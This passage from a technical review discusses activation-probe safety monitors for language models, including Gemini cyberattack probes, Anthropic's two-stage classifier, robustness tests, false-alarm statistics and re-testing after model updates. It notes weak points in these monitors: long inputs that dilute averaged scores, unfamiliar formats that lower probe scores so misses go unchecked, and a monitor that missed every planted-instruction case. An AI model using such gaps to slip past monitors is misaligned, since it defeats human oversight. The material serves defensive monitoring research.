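Moving the cut-off fixes this kind of failure, but it can't fix a probe that ranks requests badly. The five probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) had AUCs of at least 0.996 on a broad set of harmful and harmless requests, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 pairs that matched a harmful request with a harmless one. At the original cut-offs, each probe let through only 1 to 22 of the 70 harmless requests. Even cut-offs chosen on matched pairs left error rates of 23% to 33%. The original cut-offs had caused few false alarms on XSTest, a standard set of harmless requests that sound harmful, so good results on one difficult test don't guarantee good results on another.

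### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind published an account of its own probes in January 2026. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes use the hidden states of every token at one layer near the middle of the model. Each probe scores the tokens and combines the scores into one for the whole input. The simplest design takes an average:

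score = (1/n) × Σ (w · xⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the state at token j, and w is the probe's direction.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, explains why averaging token scores fails on long inputs. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores 5 and each token of harmless text scores −1. With 100 tokens of harmless text around the request, the average is 2. With 99,900 tokens, it is −0.99, close to the −1 it would be without the request. The researchers instead use a moving average, which gives half its weight to the current token and half to the previous average, and they score the input by the highest value this average reaches.

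Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, since every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the monitor, a harmless input of 900,000 tokens would set it off 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues found both problems. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens, mostly code. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to classify the inputs.

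| Classifier | Harmful, short: missed | Harmful, long: missed | Harmful, many turns: missed | Harmless, short: flagged | Harmless, long: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
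| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. MultiMax adds up the highest token score from each of its 20 scoring units. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Averaging over ten tokens smooths out single odd tokens, and the windows are still short enough that surrounding code can't hide a request.

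The results from the two linear probes suggest that long inputs left the information intact. The probes are trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores, yet one missed 99% of the harmful long inputs and the other missed under 2%. The first probe failed because of how it combined the scores. The second performed better on harmful inputs but also flagged far more harmless ones.

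Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well as the selected probe's design, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Conversations with many turns were harder. Although all the probes were trained on such conversations, the selected probe still missed 26% of the harmful ones. The moving-average probe missed only 5% but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss when setting the cut-offs, so some of the misses reflect that choice.

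To reduce errors further, Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash using two cut-offs. The probe alone classifies inputs that it scores very low or very high, and Gemini classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of sending everything. The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving because the error estimates have large uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini products.

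### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

Anthropic also combines a probe with a larger classifier, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes. A linear probe checks each exchange while Claude writes its reply, using hidden states from all the layers together. In training, the developers averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't count as harm. If the probe's score passes a cut-off, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

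final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Starting December 1, 2025, Anthropic ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system added about 1% more computation.

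The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did. But their errors were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, so the combination worked better than either alone. The second-stage classifier can therefore dismiss many of the probe's false alarms, but it can't correct a miss, because it never receives requests that the probe has scored as safe. So in this design, an unfamiliar format that lowers the probe's scores is more dangerous than one that raises them.

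The overall rate of 0.05% is low, but an average can hide a much higher rate in one format. If the system flagged 2% of requests in a format that made up 1% of traffic, and 0.03% of everything else, the overall rate would still be about 0.05%.

### Readings that held up

Some probes stay accurate when serving conditions change. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 sentiment and spam probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It measured how the probes are affected by the rounding errors that arise when a server changes its batch size or stores numbers less precisely. When the probes used the model's state at the end of the prompt, their accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed.

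The probes were steadier than the models' output. In a common low-precision number format, changing the batch size altered 0.14% of the probes' verdicts but 2.1% of the models' first generated tokens. One different token can lead to a different reply. By the twentieth token, the probes' verdicts had changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where it had stayed the same.

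This is reassuring about hardware but is weak evidence about wording, because rounding disturbs the state much less than typos do. Rounding to the low-precision format typically moved a state by about 1% of its length. The typos that David and colleagues tested rotated the state at the misspelled token by 43° to 56°, which moved it by 73% to 94% of its length. Sentiment and spam are also easy to detect, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive.

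The binding-error probes were tested on larger changes. Ravulapalli and colleagues turned each probe into an error detector by comparing its reading with the model's answer. The detector's score is the probe's confidence when the two agree and the negative of that confidence when they disagree. On familiar data, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUC 0.079 higher across 16 models.

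In a separate test on six models, not all of them among those 16, they froze the probes and introduced new nouns and actions, new distracting text, or a new amount of it. The probes' average advantage over the model's confidence was 0.100, compared with 0.120 for the same six models on familiar data. When they combined two changes, the advantage stayed positive in five models but became negative in OLMoE-1B-7B.

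The probe's advantage over the model's confidence could hold steady even as both become less accurate. Predictive entropy, which needs no probe, is a harder baseline to beat than the model's confidence. It did nearly as well as the probe on familiar data, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.025 to 0.078. Still, these frozen probes clearly weren't tied to the exact words of their training data, at least on an artificial task with one-word answers.

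### Tests before relying on a probe

A developer should set a monitor's cut-off on recent real traffic and measure false alarms and misses separately for each important format, such as long inputs, conversations with many turns, code, misspelled text and each language. The AUC can't replace these measurements. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that predicts whether an AI agent will carry out instructions planted in the material it reads. Its AUC on individual attempts was 0.92, but at the cut-off meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and considers the test slightly too small.

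The false-alarm rate should also refer to whatever a person or a second system will review. If a monitor checks an agent at every step and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless ten-step task will set it off 40% of the time, assuming the checks are independent:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate requires many harmless cases. Suppose the developer sets the cut-off at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. More than 5% of future harmless cases will score above it only if all m cases came from the lowest-scoring 95%, which has a probability of at most 0.95ᵐ. This probability falls below 5% at m = 59, so 59 cases are enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. For a rate of 0.1%, the same calculation requires 2,995 harmless cases, and a separate guarantee for each format requires that many in each. On one benchmark,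 Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% rate, so the procedure set no cut-off.

The test set should include pairs with the same meaning in different forms and pairs with similar forms but different meanings. A probe that detects only layout will fail on both, as Devbunova's did when users' messages were laid out like a benchmark. If a probe fails on a new format, training a second probe and checking the model's answers can help narrow down the cause.

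| Result on the new format | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The AUC is steady, but the false-alarm rate has changed | The scores have shifted | Reset the cut-off on harmless inputs in that format |
| The old probe's AUC has fallen, but a new probe works | The old probe doesn't transfer | Retrain it on varied formats |
| A new probe also fails, but the model's answers are still good | The probe uses the wrong token or layer, or is too simple | Try other positions and designs |
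| New probes fail at several positions, and the answers are worse | The model may have lost the information | Check that the text is still clear, then improve the model |

Developers should repeat these tests whenever the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while updating two open models. Fine-tuning lowered the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, did so in only 1% to 3%. New probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present. Duan could also repair the old probes by using unlabelled prompts to map the updated model's states back to the original's.

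That repair restores the ranking but not necessarily the false-alarm rate. When Shire and Kim applied a similar mapping, one version left the rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tested. The cut-off therefore needs rechecking after any repair to the probe.
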